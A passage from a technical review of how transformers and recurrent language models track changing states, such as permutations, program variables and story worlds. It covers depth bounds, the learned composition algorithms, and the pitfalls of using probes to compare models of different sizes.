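Complexity theorists widely believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (November 2026) still states the limit as conditional. Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP that month, a landmark result about algebraic computation, but Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

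The limit also doesn't cover every tracking task. In theory, a fixed number of layers is enough to track three cups. Any rearrangement of three cups is a rotation, possibly combined with one particular swap, and moving that swap past a rotation reverses the rotation's direction. A model can therefore count the swaps, use the count to work out each rotation's direction, and add up the rotations modulo 3. These steps require only counting, which TC0 circuits can do.

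The difficulty of state tracking also depends on how the task is worded. Merrill and colleagues note that Kim and Schuster's boxes task, in its usual format, is not NC1-complete. Its operations name the objects they move, so the last operation that mentions the book gives its location, as in the short stories. In the version that Merrill and colleagues propose, five people each hold a coin, and a sentence such as "Alice and Carl trade coins" doesn't identify the coins being traded. Similarly, tracking a chessboard is NC1-complete if the notation gives only the squares a piece moves from and to, but may be easier if it also names the piece.

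The theory doesn't explain why Llama 2 7B failed on boxes whose contents had changed, because a model could in principle answer those questions with a few layers of lookup.

A shortcut that exists in theory may also be hard to learn. Merrill and colleagues trained models on three problems, each with 60 possible states, and recorded the fewest layers that reached 90% accuracy at each sequence length. The first problem was addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. The second was A5, the even rearrangements of five objects, which is as hard as S5. In the third, order matters, but fixed-depth Boolean circuits can still solve it.

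A single-layer recurrent network learned all three problems at every length tested. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences on A5, as predicted, but they also needed more on the problem with a fixed-depth solution. Merrill and colleagues suggest that transformers may be unable to express that solution, or that training may fail to find it.

### How many layers are enough

The limit applies to sequences of unbounded length, and real texts are finite. For these, the tree of swaps suggests that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, gave a construction along these lines, but it needed different parameters for each length and some changes to the architecture. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, found one that keeps the same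 parameters at every length and repeats a block of layers more times for longer inputs. If the layers are allowed to differ from one another, a sequence of n operations needs at most

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This covers any task with a finite number of states. For 64 operations the formula gives 29 layers, and for 128 it gives 33, so a 32-layer model could handle 64. An 80-layer model could handle more than 260,000.

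By this formula, five swaps need at most 17 layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and Llama 3 70B has 80, yet on HandSwap neither did better than guessing after five swaps when it had to answer without reasoning first. The formula assumes one token per operation, whereas a real model also needs some layers to read the sentences. Even so, the 70B model is unlikely to have failed for lack of layers. More probably, it never learned in training to combine swaps in this way.

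Merrill and Sabharwal also tested what training does find. They trained transformers on 100 million A5 sequences, varying either the depth or the width, and measured the longest sequence on which a model still reached 95% accuracy. For each setting they kept the best of several runs. With the width fixed at 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the results followed

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

With the depth fixed at 6 layers and the width w between 128 and 1,024, they followed

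n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7

Going from 6 layers to 24 raises the length a model can handle from about 23 permutations to about 310, according to the first formula. Making a 6-layer model eight times wider raises it from about 9 to about 30, according to the second. Each formula is based on only a few settings, but the difference between adding depth and adding width is large and fits the theory, in which width has to grow enormously to make up for missing depth.

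So for this kind of task, a model's number of layers matters more than its number of parameters. Pythia 410M, which has more layers than Pythia 1B, should be able to learn to follow longer series of swaps, even though it did worse on Drożdż and Heilbron's stories.

### Four algorithms and the traces they leave

Li and colleagues studied how GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes compose permutations internally. Some models started from pretrained parameters and others from random ones. The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for S3 and another million for S5, and used 90% of each set for training. After every permutation, the model had to predict the current arrangement. Most of the detailed analysis concerns Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers.

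Before examining the models, Li and colleagues wrote down four algorithms that a transformer might use and worked out what results each should produce on two tests. The first test uses a linear probe at each layer to read out the current arrangement. The second, prefix patching, runs the model on a corrupted sequence that differs from the clean one only in its first permutation, then replaces a prefix of the activations at one layer with those from the clean run. The prefix length needed to restore the clean answer shows how far along the sequence the decisive information has moved by that layer.

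| Algorithm | Method | Probe for the arrangement | Prefix needed to restore the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | one permutation per layer | reads one more position correctly at each layer | one token longer at each layer |
| Parallel | everything within a fixed number of layers | reaches full accuracy at a fixed layer | very short up to that layer, then the whole sequence |
| Associative | neighbouring stretches combined in a tree | number of positions read correctly doubles at each layer | doubles at each layer |
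| Parity-associative | parity in the early layers, the rest in a tree | doubles at each layer, but a separate parity probe succeeds early | depends on whether the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity |

In the parity-associative case, if the two answers have the same parity, the prefix doubles, as it does in the associative algorithm. If their parities differ, a partial prefix can no longer restore the full answer once the early layers have computed the parity.

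The models consistently matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, on both S3 and S5. Probing and patching always indicated that a given model had learned the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on probing alone.

Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential algorithm, which is less surprising given the length of the sequences. At one permutation per layer, 100 permutations would take about 100 layers, more than any GPT-2 or Pythia model has. Combining them in a tree would take only seven levels. The absence of the parallel algorithm is more informative, at least for S3, where a fixed number of layers could have been enough.

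Other observations also support the parity-associative reading. From around the second layer of these models, the S3 probe assigned the correct arrangement a probability of about one third, as expected if parity has narrowed six possibilities to three. Patching the middle layers could produce answers that were wrong specifically in their parity. Some early attention heads also focused on odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones, and the top score was 90% in a parity-associative S3 model and 3% in an associative one.

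Models using either algorithm were accurate up to roughly the length they had trained on and then failed abruptly, but the associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative ones. In parity-associative models, the parity of the answer stayed correct at lengths where the full arrangement was already wrong.

### What decided between the two algorithms

Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on S3 and found that size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned. Architecture and starting parameters mattered much more. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the algorithms whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random parameters. Chance also played a part, since otherwise identical models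 could learn different algorithms when the training data came in a different order.

The researchers could also influence which algorithm a model learned. They trained randomly initialised models to predict the next symbol in documents made of S3 permutations, where each document favoured some permutations over others. These models then always learned the associative algorithm. Documents of completely random permutations had no such effect. Models that were first trained to predict parity learned the parity-associative algorithm, even a pretrained Pythia model that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Starting with short sequences and moving on to longer ones made no obvious difference.

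This result about size is compatible with Merrill and Sabharwal's result about depth. Models of different sizes can learn the same algorithm, while the deeper ones apply it to longer sequences. So a larger model's higher score on a tracking task doesn't imply that it uses a different strategy from a smaller model.

Earlier training can change which algorithm a model learns later, so it is plausible that training on code has an effect. Li and colleagues didn't include a code-specialised model, however, so their results don't show the direction of any such effect.

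The bigger uncertainty is whether these findings carry over to general models. In the final stage of training, Li and colleagues trained their models only on permutations and gave them the correct state after every operation. Ordinary text almost never provides this. A story doesn't list where everything is after each sentence, so training on stories puts much less pressure on a model to compute it. The experiments show what transformers can learn under strong pressure to keep a running state, but Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same mechanisms for situations described in natural language. Tang and colleagues report evidence against layer-by-layer updating in pretrained models.

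The associative algorithm also doesn't fit neatly into either of the two broad strategies. As in incremental tracking, the current state exists at every position before anyone asks for it. But the model computes that state by combining the effects of two stretches of operations, rather than by updating the previous state, so the layer at which each state becomes available depends on how many operations came before it.

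### Writing the state down

A language model can avoid the depth limit by writing out intermediate results, because whatever it has written is available again at the first layer. If a model playing the cup game writes "BAC" after the first swap and "BCA" after the second, it can work out the next arrangement from just the last one written and the next swap. Each step takes the same small amount of computation however long the game is, and the model never has to hold the effect of a long series of swaps in its hidden states.

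This is consistent with theory, provided the model writes enough steps. If the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, a transformer can solve any tracking task with a finite number of states, including S5. If it grows only with the logarithm of the length, Merrill and Sabharwal show that the model is still confined to TC0. The number of layers, however, only needs to grow logarithmically for a transformer to solve these tasks.

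Meta's Code World Model (CWM) takes this approach to programs. It has 32 billion parameters, and its training data includes execution traces of Python programs, in which a snapshot of the program's variables follows each executed line. For example, if a function receives x = 3 and then runs y = x + 1, the snapshot after that line gives y as 4 and marks x as unchanged with two dots. Ordinary source code doesn't record the resulting value of y. Training on traces therefore specialises a model in state tracking much more directly than the code training of Code Llama or Qwen2.5-Coder does.

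*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested CWM on predicting the results of short programs from two collections of Python functions. CWM was right on 85.0% of the 800 problems in CruxEval-O and 91.4% of 723 cases from HumanEval. Most of the failures were of two types.

One cause of failure was running out of tokens. CWM produces a snapshot for every line on every pass through a loop, so some traces hit the 8,000-token limit before the program finished. This happened in 0.8% of the CruxEval-O problems and 4.1% of the HumanEval cases, where CWM could have executed every line correctly and still failed.

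The other type of failure involved text values, or strings. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs in CruxEval-O but 73% of the wrong answers, excluding traces that ran out of space. To separate the effect of data type from that of program structure, Rahmani tested CWM on nested simple functions. With five nested functions, CWM got all ten test programs right in each of seven categories, including arithmetic, lists and dictionaries. On strings, it got 75% right with two nested functions and only 25% with five.

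Rahmani had kept only string functions that CWM usually got right individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If errors were independent, five in a row should succeed about 79% of the time. Rahmani attributes the errors to the way models cut text into tokens. The characters "-." form a single token alone, but that token doesn't appear when the same characters occur inside "a-.-.b", so a model asked to split the text at "-." has no matching token to find. This could reasonably explain some of the errors, but strings also differ from numbers and lists in other ways, and Rahmani didn't test a model with a different tokeniser.

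Rewriting the failed programs to show more intermediate values in the trace raised the CruxEval-O score to 90.4%. Similar rewriting raised the score on the nested string functions by only three to five points. Values missing from the trace therefore caused some of CWM's errors, but not most of the string errors.

Rahmani also gave CWM programs that rearranged five variables between 8 and 128 times. CWM wrote the full state after every step, but its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. Before each snapshot of the state, CWM has to write out the next line of the program, and the mistake was usually that it wrote the wrong line. Every later snapshot was then wrong too, even if CWM correctly applied the lines it had written. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time and left only the snapshots to the model, accuracy at 128 steps was 90%, which corresponds to less than one error per thousand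 updates.

Rahmani concludes that transformers can carry a state forward for hundreds of steps when the commands are correct, although the longest test had only 128. With written snapshots, CWM no longer needs to combine a long series of operations, but it has to keep track of where it is in the program. Its accuracy is poor evidence about what its hidden states contain, for the same reason that GPT-4o's near-perfect scores on HandSwap are.

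### When the text shows only part of the state

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the snapshots. It used traces styled after an interactive Python session (a REPL, or read-eval-print loop), in which commands shuffle the values of several variables and an occasional print statement reveals part of the result. Printing every value would have made the task trivial, because a model could ignore all commands before the last print. The models learned by next-token prediction, as language models do, and had to predict the printed values correctly.

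The researchers first trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer from Alibaba, on traces with five variables and 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy fell quickly as print statements went from one after every command to one after every fourth. When a command could rearrange all five variables at once, the model didn't learn the task.

They then trained a transformer and two versions of DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture, from scratch. Each model had 280 million parameters. The training traces had up to 64 commands and at most eight commands between print statements, and the test traces had 128 commands with a print after every sixteenth. The transformer failed, and only one version of DeltaNet learned to track the variables reliably, which it did with all five random seeds.

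The difference between the two DeltaNets is small but instructive. DeltaNet stores its state in a matrix H, which it updates at each token by

H(new) = (I − β k kᵀ) H(old) + β k vᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length one, v carries new information, and the model computes β, k and v from the current token. In the standard version, β lies between 0 and 1. In the other version it can go up to 2. Suppose two rows of H hold the values of variables a and b, and k is (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2 and nothing new to add, the update exchanges the two rows exactly. With β = 1 it replaces both with their average, and the information about which was which is gone. The standard version can erase but can't swap.

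Siems and colleagues found one attention-like head in the twelfth layer of the successful model that almost always set β close to 2. Accuracy dropped sharply when they limited β to the lower range in that head alone, but didn't change when they did the same to any other head in that layer. So researchers know where this model does its tracking and that the model depends on it.

Recurrent models don't always succeed, though. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) reports that several recent recurrent architectures trained on sequences of 128 permutations all had low accuracy on S5 at length 512.

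Differences in training data could explain why the transformer failed although Li and colleagues' 12-layer models learned to compose around 100 permutations. Li and colleagues trained their models on 900,000 sequences that gave the full correct arrangement after every permutation. Siems and colleagues used 15,000 traces with partial and infrequent answers, and each command was several tokens long. A transformer with enough layers can evidently learn to track permutations if the training data show the state often enough. Normal code is closer to the sparse traces, because programmers print a value only when they need to see it.

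The text of a real program may also not determine its state. A program can branch on a random number or on a file that the model can't see, and the model then has to track several possible states. Siems and colleagues show that even the successful kind of DeltaNet could struggle here. Suppose a program swaps items 2 and 3 with a probability of one half, then prints that item 2 is in its original place. Item 3 must then be in its original place too. But in the natural way of storing these probabilities in a linear update, the entry for item 3 stays at 0.5, because restoring it to 1 requires dividing by a total, which isn't a linear operation. Each repetition halves the entry again, until it is too small for the computer to represent. This is a mathematical argument, and the researchers didn't measure the decay in a trained model.

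## Probes on stories, and whether their scores can be compared between model sizes

Unlike the permutation data, ordinary text rarely gives the state after each operation, so general models might not keep a running state. Researchers have mostly used probes to look for one. Some results on stories were impressive, but much of the accuracy came from easy cases or from decoders that did the tracking themselves. These problems also make it hard to compare scores between small and large models.

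### Beakers and a text game

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) probed BART-base (139 million parameters) and T5-base (220 million). Both models have an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes a continuation.

The texts came from two small worlds. In Alchemy, each text lists the contents of seven beakers ("the second beaker has 2 red") and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld generates text-based games in which a player walks between rooms, opens containers and picks things up. The researchers trained the models to continue texts from these worlds, then froze the models and fitted the probes.

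For Alchemy, the probe used the average of the encoder's hidden states over a beaker's initial description. These states can reflect later instructions because the encoder reads in both directions. The encoder also turned each possible statement about the beaker into a vector. The probe applied a learned linear map to the beaker's average and picked the statement whose vector had the largest dot product with the result. For TextWorld, the probe averaged the hidden states over all mentions of an entity and labelled each statement about it true, false or unknown.

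The table gives the percentage of entities for which the probe got every fact right.

| Method | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on T5 without extra training on these worlds | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Best probe on a network with random parameters | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Always the initial state | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Always the most common final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

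The probes beat every baseline, and most of the advantage came from general pretraining. But the Alchemy probe got all seven beakers right in only 7.6% of texts with BART and 14.3% with T5.

Kim and Schuster later reanalysed the Alchemy results and found that most test cases were trivial. In 62.7% of all cases, the beaker's final contents were the same as its initial ones. In another 24.9%, the beaker was emptied, so an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" was enough to give the answer. The probe was right on 86.8% of the trivial cases and only 3.1% of the rest.

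The error analysis by Li, Nye and Andreas fits this. When the BART probe was wrong, it always predicted either the beaker's initial contents (36.8% of errors) or "empty" (63.2%). A probe that could detect only a beaker's initial contents and whether it had been drained would make the same kinds of mistakes. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated a model's own predictions on Alchemy and also reached results contrary to those of Li, Nye and Andreas.

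Li, Nye and Andreas went beyond probing by editing the models' hidden states. They took one text in which the first beaker was drained and another in which the second was drained, then copied the hidden states for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. T5's next instruction was then consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% without the copying. For BART the figure rose from 20.4% to 57.7%. This is good evidence that the models use a record of which beakers are empty, and that it is stored with the beakers' descriptions. However, the experiment only tested complete draining, which is one of the trivial cases, so it doesn't show that the models can work out what a beaker holds after several pours.

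The linear probe may also have missed some state information. When the researchers trained a full BART decoder to write out the state from the same kind of hidden states, it got all seven beakers right 53.5% of the time. They suggest that the model encodes some of the state nonlinearly. The decoder, which itself has several transformer layers, may also have done some of the tracking. It scored 0% on a randomly initialised model, but this doesn't rule out tracking by the decoder, because random hidden states also make the instructions harder to read.

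### What a model keeps while it pursues a goal

A probe for the full world state can also fail because the model doesn't need all of that state for its task. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, tested this with a planning task called RePlace. The text describes a row of containers, their current contents and their target contents. The model controls an agent standing at one container and must write a series of moves, grabs and puts that produces the target arrangement.

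The researchers sorted facts about this world into levels, using a theory from reinforcement learning:

| Level | What it preserves | Facts it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw state | everything | also the containers' names |
| World-irrelevant abstraction | enough to predict the effect of any action | which container holds each object |
| Q*-irrelevant abstraction | the long-term value of each action | the agent's position, the objects within reach, the containers still to visit |
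| π*-irrelevant abstraction | the best next action | the next object to handle and its direction |

("World-irrelevant" is a confusing name for the level that preserves how the world works.)

They probed the hidden state from which the model predicts its next word, using small two-layer networks. To compare facts with different numbers of possible answers, they calculated a recovery rate,

recovery = 100 × max(x − β, 0) / (1 − β)

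where x is the probe's score and β is the score from guessing according to how common each answer is. A rate of 0 means no better than guessing, and 100 means perfect. These are the rates for Llama 2 on the simpler version of the task:

| Fact | 13B, prompted only | 7B, fine-tuned | 13B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next object | 17.5 | 86.6 | 91.7 |
| Next object to handle | 11.6 | 77.9 | 79.6 |
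| Agent's position | 16.8 | 95.1 | 97.5 |
| Objects within reach | 44.0 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Containers still to visit | 0.0 | 45.5 | 58.7 |
| Container holding each object | 3.5 | 7.9 | 7.8 |

Fine-tuning raised the 13B model's success rate from 3% to 88%. It also made the facts that matter for the next few actions much easier to read, but the location of every object stayed nearly unreadable.

Which information is useful depends on the goal. Object colours normally made no difference to the task, and probes couldn't recover them. In a version where the agent had to paint objects, the model needed information about which colours a nearby object did *not* have to choose a legal paint action. The score of a probe for this information rose from 0 to 37.7, but a probe for the colours of all objects still reached only 1.9.

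Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that models prioritise facts relevant to the goal over a full description. This seems right for the hidden state they probed, which is used to predict the next word, but the other facts are not necessarily lost. When the researchers instead probed the hidden states at the mentions of each object, they recovered its container with a rate of 95.7. Later tokens can still attend to this information, even though it isn't gathered into the final token's hidden state. This is consistent with query-time retrieval but is only weak evidence for it, because the container of an object that never moves is written right next to the object in the text.

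The probe scores for the two fine-tuned Llama 2 models differ clearly only on the containers still to visit. In a harder version of the task, set in a grid of rooms, the 13B model succeeded 85% of the time and the 7B model 65%. Yet the probe recovered the agent's position about equally well from both (99.1 for 13B, 99.3 for 7B) and the next object slightly better from the smaller model (74.5 for 13B, 77.5 for 7B). So one model can be much better than another at a task without the facts it needs being any easier to recover with a probe.

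Size did seem to matter for two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models when the researchers prompted them without fine-tuning. The probe for the next object's direction had a recovery rate of 24.8 in the smaller model and 59.7 in the larger one, but the probe for the container holding each object had nearly the same rate in both (7.0 and 8.3).

### When the decoder does the tracking

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) tries to recover the full state after every sentence of a story. The stories come from bAbI, a collection of simple reasoning tasks. In them, four people walk between six rooms and pick up or drop three objects. If Mary picks up the football in the kitchen and then walks to the garden, the football is in the garden too, even though the last sentence doesn't mention the football.

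Liu applied a linear probe to the hidden state at the full stop of each sentence, taken from layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B. The probe identified the objects' rooms correctly 42.0% of the time and never got a whole story right. It had seven options (six rooms and "unknown"), but Liu doesn't report how often the most common one was correct, so it is hard to say how much better than guessing this is.

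Liu then built a structured decoder. It first works out where each person is and who holds each object. For each of these it looks for the sequence of values y₁, y₂, … with the highest total score:

score(y) = π(y₁) + Σₜ uₜ(yₜ) + Σₜ [A(yₜ₋₁, yₜ) + Bₜ(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)]

Here π scores the starting value, and uₜ scores each possible value given the hidden state after sentence t. Each change from one value to another gets a general score from A and a score from Bₜ that depends on the current hidden state. This model is a conditional random field. A fixed rule then gives the objects' rooms. A held object is in its holder's room, and any other object stays where it was.

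| What the decoder does | Objects' rooms right |
|---|---|
| Linear probe for the objects' rooms | 42.0% |
| Conditional random field for the objects' rooms, without the rule | 51.5% |
| People and holders from each hidden state separately, then the rule | 46.2% |
| The same, plus general change scores A | 67.4% |
| The same, plus sentence-dependent change scores Bₜ | 98.1% |

Adding Bₜ raises the decoder's accuracy from 67.4% to 98.1% because the decoder can then carry everything forward until a sentence describes a change. Without Bₜ, it can learn that people usually stay where they are, but not which sentences are the exceptions.

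Liu also ran the full decoder on middle layers of other Qwen2.5 models. It scored 98.0% at 0.5B, 98.6% at 1.5B, 98.7% at 3B and 98.1% at 7B, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs at every size. These similar scores alone don't show that the 0.5B model represents the state of a story as well as the 7B model does.

But a control in Liu rules this reading out. It replaced the hidden states with the input embeddings of the current sentence, the vectors for its words before the first layer. The decoder still scored 98.5%, although these embeddings contain nothing about earlier sentences.

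The football story shows why. After "Mary went to the garden", the decoder only needs to read that Mary is now in the garden. It has already recorded that Mary holds the football, so the fixed rule updates the football's location too. The decoder is tracking the state incrementally, and all it needs from the model is the content of one sentence at a time. Even a model that tracked no state could supply that and score about 98%, the same as a model that tracked everything. The flat line across sizes is therefore no evidence about whether the models' representations differ.

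Liu acknowledges that high accuracy doesn't prove the model maintains the state. The plain linear probe would be a much better way to compare sizes, because its input is one hidden state at a time and it can't carry information from one to the next. Liu reports its results only for the 7B model.

### How size changes a probe's score

Even if someone ran that linear probe on every model size and the score rose steadily, a better representation might not be the cause. The same is true of the probes Tang and colleagues fitted on the boxes task, and of probes on the values of program variables.

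Larger models usually have wider hidden states, and these give the probe more parameters. A linear probe with C classes needs C × (d + 1) parameters for hidden states with d entries. Qwen2.5 0.5B has hidden states with 896 entries and the 7B model has 3,584. For 11 classes, such as ten rooms and "unknown", the counts are

0.5B: 11 × (896 + 1) = 9,867
7B: 11 × (3,584 + 1) = 39,435

The 7B model's probe has four times as many weights as the 0.5B model's. A linear classifier with d inputs can generally fit any labels, even random ones, on up to d + 1 examples. If both probes train on 2,000 examples, the 7B probe could therefore memorise the whole training set even if the labels were random, while the 0.5B probe almost certainly couldn't.

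This may raise or lower the larger model's score, depending on the test. Memorising helps when the same names, rooms and sentences recur, as they do in stories built from templates. If little recurs, the wider probe may overfit and do worse. The problem is greater for more flexible probes. A probe that also uses products of pairs of entries has about sixteen times as many parameters on the 7B model as on the 0.5B. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) could fit such a probe to Pythia 70M within its computing budget, but not to the 160M or 410M model.

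Choosing a layer also complicates the comparison. Researchers often report the score at the best layer, which gives Pythia 12B 36 chances at a lucky high score and Pythia 70M only 6. Selecting the layer on one set of texts and testing on another avoids this. Ties between layers are harder to deal with. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that several layers of the same small network could reach perfect accuracy on a bracket-counting task, so the "best" one changed from run to run, in one network between layers 2 and 3. Deleting the probed direction removed 12 to 14% of the model's above-chance accuracy at one of these layers and none at the other. Jiang therefore takes the shallowest layer within half a point of the maximum.

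Comparing the same layer number isn't obviously fair either. Layer 14 is halfway through Qwen2.5 7B, but 58% of the way through the 0.5B model and 39% of the way through the 3B. A common remedy is to compare layers at the same relative depth, which makes sense if larger models spread the same computation over more layers. If the computation takes a fixed number of layers whatever the model's size, the same layer number is the better match. Jiang's results on brackets are a reason not to assume that larger models spread the computation out. Deleting a probed direction did most damage at layer 7 in Pythia 160M and at layer 9 in Pythia 410M, which has twice as many layers. The damage varied a lot between runs, so this is only suggestive. The safest option is to plot every layer by both layer number and relative depth.

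Models of different sizes also differ in how well they do the task. If a 7B model answers 90% of questions correctly and a 0.5B model 40%, the state may be more readable in the larger model only because that model does the task better. Researchers can compare models at equal accuracy to find out whether they represent the state differently. In one of Jiang's experiments, the contents of a stack of open brackets were more readable in small networks trained to report them than in those trained to report only the stack's size. In larger models, this difference disappeared when Jiang probed them at the point in training where each first reached the same accuracy.

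Finally, the arrangement of hidden states may change with model size for reasons unrelated to tracking. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, 2026) studied seven Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B and three models from other families. A language model's last step multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to score every possible next token. Xu tested whether the distances between hidden states line up more closely with the directions this matrix uses to compute the scores than with random sets of directions of equal size.

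Every model showed this alignment, but in Pythia models with hidden states of up to 1,024 entries, the late layers gradually lost it during training, even while predictions kept improving. Models with 2,048 entries or more kept it. Xu traces the loss to a few dominant directions that drift away from what the matrix reads. Removing those directions restored the alignment, so the useful structure was still present.

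A linear probe could in principle ignore those dominant directions, but a probe that penalises large weights, or one that keeps only the directions with the most variance, might not. Such a probe could score worse on a small model's late layers even if the model tracked the state well.

Xu's boundary falls between Pythia 410M and 1B. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed a fixed middle layer for bindings and found a gap in the same place. The 160M and 410M models scored near chance, while those from 1B up scored between 0.65 and 0.71. Extra depth can't explain the gap, because the 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M. But the 1B model is twice as wide, which changes the model and also gives the probe more parameters.

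The effect of size on geometry can, however, depend on the kind of text and on the models' training. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how tree-like the hidden states are in Qwen2.5 models. The larger general model's hidden states were less tree-like than the smaller one's on mathematics and code, but more tree-like on two sets of ordinary-language questions. Among the models specialised in mathematics, the larger one's hidden states were less tree-like on everything tested.

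### Control tasks and embedding baselines

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set. The hidden states can't contain these labels, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then define

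selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A small neural network predicted slightly more of the real labels, 97.3%, but it also predicted 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

Selectivity can also reverse a ranking. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang think word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise. A gap between model sizes could also disappear. If a probe scored 60% on a 0.5B model and 75% on a 7B model, but 20% and 35% on the control task, its selectivity would be 40 for both.

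For stories, one control would assign each distinct sentence, such as "Mary went to the garden", a random room that stays the same wherever the sentence occurs. Position in the text also needs a control, because every object's location in Liu's stories starts as "unknown". A probe that could read only how far the story had progressed would therefore have an advantage in predicting locations.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run, and early states succeed more often than late ones. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so position gives the probes no advantage over the control. The probes still beat it by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for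 Qwen2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks, arguing that their random labels create an artificial task that the ideal probe would solve by memorisation, whereas real labels depend on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb). *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, which accounts for both the probe's accuracy and the effort of fitting it.

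A bigger limitation for state tracking is that selectivity measures memorisation, and a decoder can track state without memorising anything. Liu's decoder has a rule for moving objects that wouldn't fit random labels, so it might do badly on them and look highly selective even if it were doing the tracking itself.

To check for this, researchers use an embedding baseline. They fit the same probe to the model's input embeddings and report how much the hidden states add to its score. Liu's decoder on the 7B model scores 98.1 on the hidden states and 98.5 on the embeddings, a difference of −0.4 points. In the Qwen2.5 models the embeddings are as wide as the hidden states, so the probe has the same number of parameters in both cases. A stricter baseline uses a network of the same design with random parameters, whose attention mixes information between words even though it is untrained. Measured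 against that baseline, training accounted for only about 10 of the 75 points in the Alchemy result.

Researchers could also compress every model's hidden states to the same number of dimensions before fitting the probe. Every probe would then have the same number of parameters, but the compression may discard a state that the model stores in directions with little variance.

### Removing what the probe reads

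Better baselines still can't show that a model uses what a probe reads. One common test is to delete the probe's direction from the hidden state while the model runs. If w is that direction, scaled to length one, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (h · w) w

Jiang shows that information is usually still there after researchers try to remove it from a model. Whether the model's accuracy drops therefore doesn't show whether it needed the information, though researchers interpret it that way.

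Suppose a model stores the same value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Deleting the direction it reads leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first entry and doesn't change if it uses the second, but y remains readable either way.

Jiang trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on three tasks: the parity of a string of bits, the composition of S3 permutations and the depth of nested brackets. Each network had four layers and hidden states with 128 entries. After deleting one direction, Jiang fitted a new probe, which came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases.

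The better test repeats the process. Researchers fit a probe, delete its direction, fit another probe to what remains, and continue until no linear probe beats chance. They then delete all of these directions together in the running model and calculate

relative drop = (normal accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (normal accuracy − chance)

Deleting many directions can damage a model whatever they contain, so Jiang also deleted the same number of random ones. In the transformer trained on permutations, deleting the full set caused a relative drop of 0.97, compared with 0.04 for random directions. The information was therefore essential, although it had looked irrelevant when deleting a single direction caused a drop of at most 4.9% on parity and permutations.

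By contrast, when Jiang deleted 23 directions from one recurrent model trained on parity, a new probe scored at chance, but the model's answers were as good as before. The model may have stored the parity in a nonlinear form, or not needed it at that layer. So high probe accuracy at a layer isn't enough to show that the model depends on a linear representation there.

Applying this test to stories would need another control, because deleting every direction that encodes the football's location might also damage the model's ability to name any room. The control would check that the model still answers correctly about objects whose locations the deleted directions don't encode. Deleting random directions doesn't test for this damage.

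Comparing sizes is also difficult because wider hidden states have more room for copies of the same information. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia 160M and a recurrent model of similar size on parity, then deleted up to 256 directions from each. The relative drops were large, at 0.71 and 0.89, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. But across the runs on these pretrained models, linear probes fell to chance within the 256-direction limit in only 4 of 16 cases, so the models could depend on the information more than these drops show.

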